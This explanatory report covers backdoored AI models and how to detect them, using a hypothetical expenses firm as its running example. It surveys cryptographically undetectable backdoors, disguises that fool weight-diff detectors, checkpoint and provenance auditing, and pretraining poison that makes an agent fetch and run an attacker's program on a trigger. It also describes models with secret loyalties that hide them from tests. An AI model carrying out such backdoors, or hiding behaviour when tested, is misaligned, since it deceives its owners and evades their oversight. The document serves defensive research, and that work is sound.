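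The published tests are too small to establish the false-alarm rate. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of 13. At that false-alarm rate, fewer than 1% of flagged models would be backdoored, so the company would need a second check, such as trying a recovered trigger on new prompts.

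The expenses firm is in a different position because it has already seen suspicious approvals. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that its February version has the backdoor, a positive result from the same scanner raises this to about 98%. A negative result lowers it to about 9%, which may still be too high for a model that approves payments.

Even that figure holds only if the scanner catches 90% of backdoors like this one. None of the detectors described here has been shown to do that for a model that simply approves the wrong claims. If the scanner caught only 20%, a negative result would lower the firm's estimate only from 50% to 45%.

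## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by testing

Each scanner in the previous section missed at least one backdoor that a better scanner might have caught. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if standard cryptography is secure, an attacker can build a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing of the model's answers will reveal.

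In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides whether to approve loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company has kept a secret way to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

### Digital signatures

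A digital signature is a number that shows who approved a message. The signer generates two long numbers together, a signing key that stays secret and a verification key that anyone can see:

signature = Sign(signing key, message)

Verify(verification key, message, signature) = accept or reject

Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the signing key can make one. Changing a single letter of the message makes its signature invalid. Phones use these signatures to check that a software update came from the manufacturer.

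In a secure signature scheme, a forger can see valid signatures on as many messages as they like and still have almost no chance of signing a new message. Trying every possibility is hopeless, since a 512-bit signature has about 10^154 possible values. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

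### A trigger that only the attacker can make

The attacker starts with a normal model h and adds a signature check. The input has three parts: w is most of the application, y is one bit that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and σ is a stretch of unimportant detail. The backdoored model h̃ works like this:

- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), h̃ gives the answer encoded by y.
- Otherwise, h̃ gives the same answer as h.

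To use the backdoor, the attacker signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. On a scanned receipt, the attacker could hide a 512-bit signature by changing the shade of 512 pixels too slightly for anyone to notice.

Now suppose a tester had a fast program that could find an input on which h̃ and h disagree. Anyone could use it to forge signatures:

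1. Take somebody's public verification key.
2. Build h̃ with it, which requires no secret.
3. Run the tester's program until it finds an input on which the two models disagree.
4. Read the signature from that input. It must be valid, because the models agree on every other input.

If the signature scheme is secure, no such program can exist, even if the tester also has the clean model for comparison. Reading the weights of h̃ doesn't help to find a trigger either, because they contain only the verification key, which can be used to check a signature but not to make one.

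A secret password would also be hard to guess, but anyone who saw it once could use it on other inputs. A signature works only for the message it signs. If the expenses firm caught one signed claim, it could resubmit that claim and see the backdoor work, but it couldn't create a different claim that triggered the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

An inspector who reads the model file might notice the signature check, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. They have a separate proof for an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer, built from what are known as random Fourier features:

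answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The training program picks the gᵢ and bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the wᵢ. The attacker runs the correct program on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing a secret key k and then drawing each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by half a turn, which flips the cosine's sign because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ. A total of 3.1 becomes about −3.1, so a refusal becomes an approval.

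The altered numbers look like ordinary random numbers to an inspector. Telling them apart would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers think these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction works for single-layer networks with another common type of neuron, under a different assumption about hidden patterns in random data.

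Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can easily copy this backdoor by subtracting one from the other to get k. Copying it may not be worthwhile, though, because Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the attacker's.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended this kind of proof to deep networks. Their backdoor is almost invisible even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. But the proof applies only if the first layer is random and stays frozen during training, and the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the attacker change any input in a way that barely affects the output, rather than choose the answer.

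### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can protect an undetectable backdoor from fine-tuning by running three copies of a network side by side and taking the majority output. Each slope in the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. Such a change can affect at most one copy, and the other two still form a majority. Every slope is therefore zero, and training leaves the weights unchanged, whatever the data.

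This attack would be rather conspicuous in practice, since an owner would soon notice that the model couldn't learn anything. The proof also requires each copy to output a strict yes-or-no answer, whereas language models produce probabilities.

In a less extreme but more worrying version, the rest of the model learns normally and the signature check usually still survives training. Ordinary inputs never contain a valid signature, so the check's output stays at zero and the gradient doesn't reach its weights, much as it doesn't reach b in the two-weight model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoors hidden in random weights could also survive further training.

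### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the same researchers later helped develop a defence. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5 safely, a user picks a random number, say 38, and asks the program for 7 + 38 and 5 − 38, which should return 45 and 67. The user then asks it to add those, which should give 12. Each attempt uses three calls, so fewer than half of the attempts should go wrong, and a majority vote over many attempts will almost certainly be right. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 7 + 5 would gain nothing,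 because the user never asks that question directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues applied this to models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to a straight line. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a line with it. If these are 3 and 5 units away in the same direction and the model's answers are 16 and 20, extending the trend back gives 10 for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median.

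They also have a method that produces a whole clean model, for problems such as small decision trees. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses trusted data to work out how much each one matters. The result barely depends on which accurate model the defender started with, so the attacker has almost no influence on it.

These guarantees depend on three conditions:

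- The suspect model is accurate on average. The defender can check this with a modest amount of trusted data.
- The inputs are evenly spread over the whole range of possibilities.
- The true answers are close to a known kind of simple function. An attacker must not be able to influence this.

The required accuracy can be very high. For a decision tree that asks seven questions about 128 yes-or-no inputs, the theorem for whole models applies only if the suspect model makes fewer than about one mistake in 590,000 answers. The straight-line method magnifies errors, so with 100 inputs the model must usually be accurate to within 0.0005 to guarantee a corrected answer within 1 of the true value.

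No version of this defence can work efficiently for every problem. If the right answers follow no pattern, the defender cannot infer the answer they need from answers to other questions, and might as well train a new model. Language does have patterns, but there is no known rule for working out the right decision on one expense claim from a model's decisions on random others.

The 2022 paper had suggested the simpler defence of averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's own changes. An attacker who targets a particular input can also corrupt the answers to everything near it without noticeably reducing overall accuracy.

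### How far the proofs reach fine-tuned language models

The signature construction can add a backdoor to any classifier, including a language model that approves claims. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a 512-bit signature would fit into about 33 tokens. It would look like random text, but many invoice references do too. It is harder to say whether an attacker could get a signature check into a language model's weights.

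Poisoned fine-tuning data alone is apparently not enough to install such a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who relies only on the answers in poisoned examples can't install a trigger rule that is infeasible to learn. If training on the attacker's examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. But nobody can learn to forge signatures from examples, so training can't teach a model to recognise them from examples either.

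Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers and the trigger rule was

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

where the weights w were secret. In the easy version, only one position in the list mattered. In the hard version, all the weights were random. Other experiments used published attacks in which the trigger was a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choice. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger.

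The table shows how well each side's model distinguished new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model (%) | Defender's model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94 | 85–93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51 | 48–51 |
| Sentence structure | 86 | 84 |
| Writing style | 79 | 80 |
| Word choice | 90 | 88 |

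With sixteen secret weights, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on but couldn't recognise new triggers. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule. Sixteen weights are too few for real cryptographic security, so this result shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn the rule, not that learning it is impossible.

Kaneko's result is hard for an owner to use because the defender needs many labelled triggers, and the expenses firm has only a handful of wrong approvals. Kaneko also tried generating the labels by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, but mostly failed when it required ten strings together. The search also used the attacker's exact output, which an owner might not know.

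Ordinary backdoors can also be hard to detect by testing, because a long random trigger phrase is practically impossible to guess even without cryptography. The scanners described earlier may still find them because poisoned models often leak their training data or respond to part of the trigger, but a backdoor that checks for a cryptographic signature need not do either.

Whether an attacker can install a signature check therefore depends on their access. A data supplier who can only add poisoned answers can't, but an insider or distributor who writes the weights directly might. Kaneko reports that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An agent could also send its input to an outside program that checks signatures. Kaneko's proof excludes this case, but the firm could look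 for such calls in its network traffic.

Hiding the check from someone who reads the weights is much harder. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof compares the weights with a known random distribution, and a pretrained model's weights don't follow one. Bogdanov and colleagues describe another approach by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers language models. It uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but is infeasible to understand. The approach is far too inefficient for practical use, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled code.

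### Testing an earlier checkpoint

The expenses firm can't certify its February checkpoint by testing, however many tests the checkpoint passes. If the checkpoint contained a signature backdoor, it would give the same answers as a clean model on every input the firm could realistically try. If the firm thought there was a 50% chance of such a backdoor before testing, it should still put the chance at 50% afterwards.

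A claim known to have set off the backdoor is much more useful than new test cases. The firm could run it through the February checkpoint, then scramble the suspicious details and run it again. If the checkpoint approves only the original, the backdoor was probably there in February. If it refers both versions to a person, it might still have a backdoor that uses a different key.

The firm can also still compare files, which the proofs don't rule out. Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by comparison with the models that honest training could have produced, not with a particular saved copy. If the firm has a trusted copy of its January base model, a hash check will reveal any later change to the file, even if nobody can work out what the change does. The check doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor before January, because both copies would contain it.

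The February checkpoint is harder to check, because honest fine-tuning changes the weights too. The firm would need to repeat the training from its provenance record and see whether the result matches. That record should also show where the random numbers came from, since the attack on random features used the right program and the right data and tampered only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly so that no single dishonest server controls them.

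## Using earlier versions and training records to find when the backdoor entered

An investigator who has only the suspect model must search billions of weights for anything odd. With a trusted earlier version, they can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine only what changed. When Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit checkpoints without a clean copy to compare them with, it misclassified 47 of 114 backdoored checkpoints as clean. A series of saved versions, with good records of how the owner made each one, can also show roughly when the attack happened.

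### Comparing a model with its base

Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods on the same set of backdoored models, all fine-tuned from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The methods differ in what they subtract:

- **Weights:** the base model's weights from the suspect's.
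- **Activations:** the base model's average activations from the suspect's, on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts.
- **Outputs:** the base model's scores for possible next tokens from the suspect's, on 1,000 ordinary texts.

Each method turns the difference into a ranked list of words. One of the backdoors made the model bring up whales, so a good method should put "whale" near the top. None of the methods needs the trigger or the training data.

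The weight method builds on *Watch the Weights* (2025), in which Zhong and Raghunathan used weight differences to monitor the requests a model receives. It looks at the tables through which each layer adds to the model's activations, and splits the change in each table into simple parts:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part works like the rank-one weight edits described earlier, adding something along the direction u, and σ is the strength of the effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four strongest directions from each table and translate them into words:

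word scores = W_U · norm(Ju)

J is a table of numbers that estimates how the later layers would transform u. The norm step rescales the result, and W_U converts it into a score for every word. Without J, the calculation treats a direction in the middle of the model as if it reached the output unchanged, which often gives a worse list.

With the best available version of J, the weight method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten, out of 72,558 words, in 11 of 12 tests. For the whale backdoor, "whale" came first, followed by "the", "for" and other common words and fragments. An auditor reading that list would probably notice "whale". But the researchers chose the words to look for in advance, and some backdoors have no obvious word. For one that switched off refusals, they had to look for words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which the model used less often when the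 trigger was present.

### Disguises and false leads

The table shows how highly the best weight and activation methods, and the output method, ranked whale-related words when the researchers disguised the backdoor in different ways. A rank of 1 is best.

| What the method compares | No disguise | No trace without the trigger | Shuffled neurons | Only input tables trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
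| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The first disguise defeats methods that rely on ordinary text. Even when the undisguised model wasn't talking about whales, it gave whale words a slightly higher probability than the base model did. The researchers removed this trace in training by penalising those words whenever the trigger was absent.

The other two disguises defeat the weight method. An attacker can shuffle a model's neurons and rearrange the tables that connect them to match, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Subtraction then compares each neuron with an unrelated one, so the result is mostly noise. An attacker can also train only the tables that read the activations, leaving the ones that the method examines unchanged.

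Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend combining weight methods with activation or output methods. An attacker could presumably combine the disguises too, but shuffling would look suspicious because ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly.

A difference between two models can also be harmless. To check, the researchers trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The whale words did not rank highly in the whale controls, but the refusal words did in the refusal controls, and in one version of that test they ranked as highly as in the backdoored model. The refusal result showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which would also be true of harmless safety training.

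They had the same problem when they searched for triggers instead of behaviours. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked those words highly in the controls. If the expenses firm made this comparison, the supplier's name might stand out only because honest claims often mention it, so the firm would still have to test whether the name changes the model's decisions.

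*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) uses an even stricter control. Some of its harmless models also follow a hidden rule when a phrase appears, such as adding an ordinary header to a web request. A useful detector has to distinguish these from models whose hidden rule does damage.

The biggest doubt about the whale results is whether they would hold with less poisoned data. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the backdoor was a large part of what changed in the models. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a real attack might poison a much smaller share, and that the strongest directions of change might then reflect the legitimate training and hide the backdoor.

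An owner who lacks the exact base model may be able to use a close relative. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compared a backdoored Llama-2 model with the ordinary chat version, which shares its base but isn't its ancestor. On requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, the difference between the models was 4.6 to 5.8 standard deviations above the average difference. This pointed to tampering with refusals but did not reveal the trigger. It is also weaker evidence than a comparison with a direct ancestor, because two separately trained models will differ somewhat on sensitive requests even without a backdoor.

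### Reading an adapter's weights

An adapter already contains the difference from the base model, so the owner doesn't need to subtract anything. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model, the owner can recover that difference by subtracting the original base model from the merged one.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for changes concentrated in a single direction. They reasoned that a backdoor often links one trigger to one response, while an ordinary task requires more varied changes. One of their measures is

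concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r)

where the σs are the strengths of the adapter's separate directions, in descending order. Strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.8, and strengths of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The detector combines five such measures from each of four attention tables.

The detector correctly classified all 100 test adapters, half of them poisoned, for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. But the researchers had trained it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model, and the poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the test. The main test adapters all changed only one layer. An attacker who spread the backdoor over more directions might evade detection, which the researchers leave as an open problem.

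Lelle found almost the opposite pattern. In adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, concentration detected poisoning little better than guessing. The size of the change varied more from one table to another in the poisoned adapters, and this variation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, by contrast, found that size was one of their weakest clues.

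Differences in the adapters may explain the disagreement, since Lelle's changed every layer and included tables outside the attention mechanism. Lelle's measure also failed to carry over to a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, where a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only about 65% of the time (chance is 50%). The random starting point of training affected the measure more than the poison did. Even on the smaller model, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

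Ordinary training choices can also cause false alarms. When Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of them scored just above the threshold for a backdoor. Rescaling every model's changes to a typical size removed these false alarms, and the detector still detected every backdoored model in the test. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) likewise found that the overall size of a change was a weak sign of a backdoor, across poison rates from 1% to 50%.

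An owner therefore needs clean adapters trained in much the same way as the suspect one. The expenses firm could make some by training a few on its own trusted records, with the same base model, rank and learning rate. This would be harder for an adapter from a stranger who hadn't disclosed the settings.

### Finding the first bad version

The firm knows one claim that sets off the backdoor, so it can run that claim through saved versions to find the first one that wrongly approves it. If there are 32 versions and the backdoor remained once it appeared, the firm can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which will take about five tests.

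That version was certainly made after the compromise point, but the version before it isn't necessarily clean. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a few extra poisoned examples can take an attack from almost never working to nearly always working. A checkpoint saved just before that jump would pass the firm's test even though it had already been trained on most of the poisoned examples. Testing the claim therefore gives only the latest possible date for the attack.

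Subtracting each version's weights from those of the next may help to narrow down when the backdoor entered. The difference between the February and April versions contains only the changes from the April run, so it has fewer legitimate changes that could obscure a backdoor than the difference between January and August. If the suspicious change first appears there, the firm knows to examine the April run's data and code next.

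### Hashes and signatures

The firm also needs to know that its saved versions are genuine. If it records the file's hash (a short fingerprint) each time it saves a model, it can check later whether anyone has altered or replaced the file. A digital signature on the hash also shows who approved that version.

Regular hash checks can show quite precisely when someone swapped a model file. If the running model matched its recorded hash on 1 July but not on 1 August, someone changed it in July, and the firm can search that month's access logs. The firm should store the hashes somewhere that people with access to the models can't edit, or an attacker could replace both the model and its hash.

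Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking the weights of deployed models against a fixed hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also suggest requiring more than one person to authorise a new model, and having someone independent confirm that the model in use is the one approved. Hash checks work much less well during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

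A matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the hash was recorded. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the hash also doesn't cover the rest of the system. The model may be clean while the documents it looks up, the tools it uses or the instructions it receives at start-up are poisoned.

Protection against tampering can block a rollback. Some systems number every update and reject older versions, because attackers sometimes restore old software with known flaws. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) notes that this also blocks legitimate rollbacks. A firm with such a system needs an authorised way to make exceptions, preferably set up before an emergency.

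### Proof-of-Learning

An auditor can check how a model got its weights, which hashes can't show, by repeating some of the training. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method for this called Proof-of-Learning. The developer keeps the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

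Proof-of-learning was designed to let developers prove that they had carried out the training, and it isn't well suited to finding backdoors. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) explains that repeating long stretches of training is too expensive for large language models, and that a backdoor may change the weights too little to be detected by comparing them with the recorded ones. Fang and colleagues (2023) also criticize the method in "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think".

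The beginning of training is especially hard to check. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) found that honest repetitions of the same training differ more when the model starts from random weights, which makes tampering easier to hide. It suggests that later training would probably remove a backdoor planted that early. Souly and colleagues saw this happen when they put all their poison at the start of a fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so early variation between honest repetitions should be less of a problem there.

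### Repeating one step at a time

Seddik and colleagues' own method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks single steps while training is still going on:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights, W_t.
2. The trainer updates the whole model and gives the auditor the new weights, together with the data and settings they say they used.
3. The auditor goes back to W_t and repeats the step with the declared data, but updates only the last layer or last few layers.
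4. The auditor compares the two versions of those layers.

The step passes if

‖W_v − W_p‖ < ε

where W_p is the trainer's version of the late layers and W_v is the auditor's. The left side measures the total distance between them: square the difference for every weight, add up the squares and take the square root. The auditor sets the threshold ε by repeating honest training several times and seeing how much the results normally vary.

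When checking a single training step, the auditor can save time by leaving the early layers unchanged. The training program computes every gradient before it changes any weight, so the late layers should change by the same amount whether or not the early layers are updated. This no longer holds after the first step, because the trainer's early layers have changed and the auditor's haven't. When Seddik and colleagues tried to check up to four steps at once, detection became less reliable.

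They tested the method on four small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using batches of 16 examples. One attack taught the models to refuse harmless requests when a trigger was present. The table shows the average percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded when different shares of each batch were poisoned.

| Model | 10% poisoned, with trigger | 10% poisoned, no trigger | 25% poisoned, with trigger | 25% poisoned, no trigger |
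|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 56.4 | 7.7 | 88.1 | 32.0 |
| Falcon 3, 1B | 42.7 | 11.3 | 69.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 15.7 | 5.6 | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 24.5 | 8.7 | 84.1 | 46.4 |

A second attack, meant to make models answer harmful requests, was much less effective. With 10% of the batch poisoned, it succeeded on 2% to 18% of triggered requests, and in three of the four models the success rate was about the same as without an attack.

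When the trainer poisoned 10% of a batch but declared clean data, checking only the last layer revealed the deception in most of the models. In the Llama model, this check worked only once half the batch was poisoned, but checking a few more layers revealed smaller amounts. The method also caught trainers who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps. Three hidden steps produced more than three times the distance produced by a single poisoned step.

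A check could be about three times as fast as the training step itself, so checking every step would add roughly a third to the computing time in the best case. Checking a random sample would cost less. If the auditor checks a fraction q of the steps and the trainer secretly poisons m of them, then

chance of checking at least one poisoned step = 1 − (1 − q)^m

With q = 5% and m = 60, the chance is about 95%. The trainer must not know in advance which steps the auditor will pick. Each check covers only its own step, so if poison entered at an earlier, unchecked step, a later check can still pass because the poison is already in its starting weights.

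The attacks in these tests were fairly crude. With 25% of the data poisoned, the models refused 15% to 46% of ordinary requests even without the trigger, which any owner would notice. The experiments show that a replay can detect undeclared data, but not how well it would work against a careful attacker with a much larger model. The method also requires the trainer and auditor to use identical hardware, and it is poorly suited to adapters because LoRA usually leaves the last layer unchanged. An auditor might be able to repeat the adapter's own updates instead, but Seddik and colleagues did not test this.

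### Poison in the declared data

A replay can only show whether the trainer used the data and settings they declared. If the declared data is poisoned, the auditor will train on the same data, get the same weights and approve the step. This can happen even if the trainer is honest.

Suppose the attacker altered the supplier's file in March, before the expenses firm used it in April. Repeating the April run with that file will reproduce the backdoored model. If an employee secretly added other examples during the run, the replay will not match the backdoored model. A match would therefore point to the declared file or the starting model as the source of the backdoor, and a mismatch would point to the run itself.

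The firm then has to use the provenance record to work out where the file came from and who changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source and date of collected data, every filter or change applied to it, and which model wrote any synthetic examples. They suggest keeping the data on storage where people can add files but not alter old ones, and checking the copies against their hashes from time to time.

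With such a record, the firm could compare the supplier's March delivery with its earlier ones, or ask the supplier for the original. It could also search for examples that might have taught the model to approve the wrong claims. Finding the examples behind a known behaviour is an open research problem, but Banerjee and Aarne think it is more manageable than filtering out every possible kind of poison in advance.

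*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares two hypothetical companies. Both test their finished models equally carefully, but only the first tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way. At the second, an attacker can add examples that nobody will ever inspect. Forethought expects that testing without tracking will eventually fail to stop the most dangerous attacks. The note sensibly concludes that companies may have to build the record-keeping system years before they need it.

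### Storage and training that doesn't repeat exactly

The most complete record would include the weights before and after every training step, the gradients, the optimizer state, the random numbers and the batch of data. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one copy of the weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving a copy after each of 10,000 steps would take 160 terabytes, and saving the optimizer state as well could multiply that several times.

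The fine-tuning data takes up far less space than the checkpoints. A hundred thousand short examples might take a few hundred megabytes, so the firm has little reason to delete them. It could keep all the data, the order in which the program used it, the code and the random seeds, along with occasional checkpoints. An auditor could then recreate a missing version by repeating the training from the last checkpoint before it.

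Rerunning the same training often doesn't produce exactly the same model. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it rounds the 1 away. If it subtracts the large numbers first, the answer is 1. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences build up over many training steps.

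This makes it harder to choose a threshold. If ε is too low, honest training will fail the check, and if it is too high, a small malicious change can pass as rounding error. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may be unable to rule out tampering, and they call for more work on training that gives exactly the same result each time. Until then, the firm would benefit from also recording the hardware and software versions and saving pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random points in the run. Months later, an auditor could use these pairs to check single steps, which are too short for rounding differences to build up.

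### Rollback auditing

Old checkpoints can also help when the owner doesn't know whether a model has a hidden aim. Banerjee proposes rollback auditing for this case in an essay for The Substrate, a newsletter from the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The auditor examines an older, less capable version of the model instead of the current one.

Testing earlier versions is most useful against what Banerjee and Aarne call sophisticated secret loyalties, where a model works for the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger. A very capable model might recognise a test and hide its loyalty. An earlier version might have the same loyalty but be worse at hiding it. Forethought similarly guesses that ordinary tests could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of early 2026 but might fail as models improve.

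Going back to an earlier version is less likely to help when the backdoor has a simple trigger. The backdoor in the expenses firm's model stays inactive until the supplier's name appears, so the model doesn't need to recognise a test or plan a deception. An older version with the same backdoor would pass the same tests.

Rollback auditing requires a checkpoint from after the compromise point, whereas recovery requires one from before it. If an attacker gave a model a secret loyalty in April, the February version would be useless for the audit because it predates the loyalty. A version from May might be ideal if it was already capable enough for the loyalty to show in its behaviour. An owner who deletes every suspicious checkpoint as soon as they find a clean one may therefore destroy the best evidence.

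A positive audit result is also easier to interpret than a negative one. Finding the loyalty in the May version would show that the attack happened in May or earlier, and the owner could then examine April. Finding nothing would leave three possibilities: the attack came later, the model hid its loyalty, or the model was still too weak to act on that loyalty. A clean audit alone would not show that the May version was safe to restore.

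## Studies in which the earlier version is already poisoned

A rollback fails mainly when the restored version already has the backdoor. This would happen to the expenses firm if someone had tampered with its base model before January. Testing the January model may not reveal the backdoor, since some appear only after further training.

### Poison in the pretraining text

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, Hu and colleagues studied an outside attacker who can add documents to the pretraining text but can't change anything afterwards. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 short documents. The backdoor was meant to get an agent that runs commands on a computer to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

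One version of the poison imitated conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and ran the command. Another stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, like a manual page or a forum answer. The prose worked far better, reaching 92.7% on the main measure in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't remove a false belief, because nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

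All the later training was clean. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The more dangerous trigger was any file path containing the name "Anthropic". A user at the targeted company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything. The other trigger was a rare string of punctuation that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table gives attack success for the prose poison after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs.

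| Model size | File path, any of 32 samples (%) | File path, single sample (%) | Rare string, any of 32 samples (%) | Rare string, single sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7B | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4B | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The 92.7% figure is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. On a single attempt, the attack worked about half the time. If every request were equally vulnerable, 32 attempts would almost certainly include a success, but about 7% of requests had none, so the backdoor must be much stronger on some requests than on others. The 92.7% figure is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users, while the single-attempt rate is relevant to a user who asks once.

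Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After the later training, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and the clean models never produced it.

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The averages in their main experiments support this, although individual runs varied a lot (from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle size). Their smaller tests fit this conclusion less well. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% and the 4-billion-parameter model only 0.8%. The larger model was trained on two and a half times as much clean text, and each figure comes from one run, so this doesn't refute the trend, but it is a reason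 for caution about extending it to models hundreds of times larger.

The attack also needed more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues implanted with 250. With 250, none of the models tested produced the command after clean training. With 2,500, the largest model did so on 1.4% of requests when given 32 attempts at each.

### Going back to the pretrained model

A developer who found this backdoor would probably test the pretrained version next and might well conclude that it was clean. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in only 3.8% of samples after pretraining, but in 48.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once fine-tuning taught it that format, it could act on what it had learned during pretraining.

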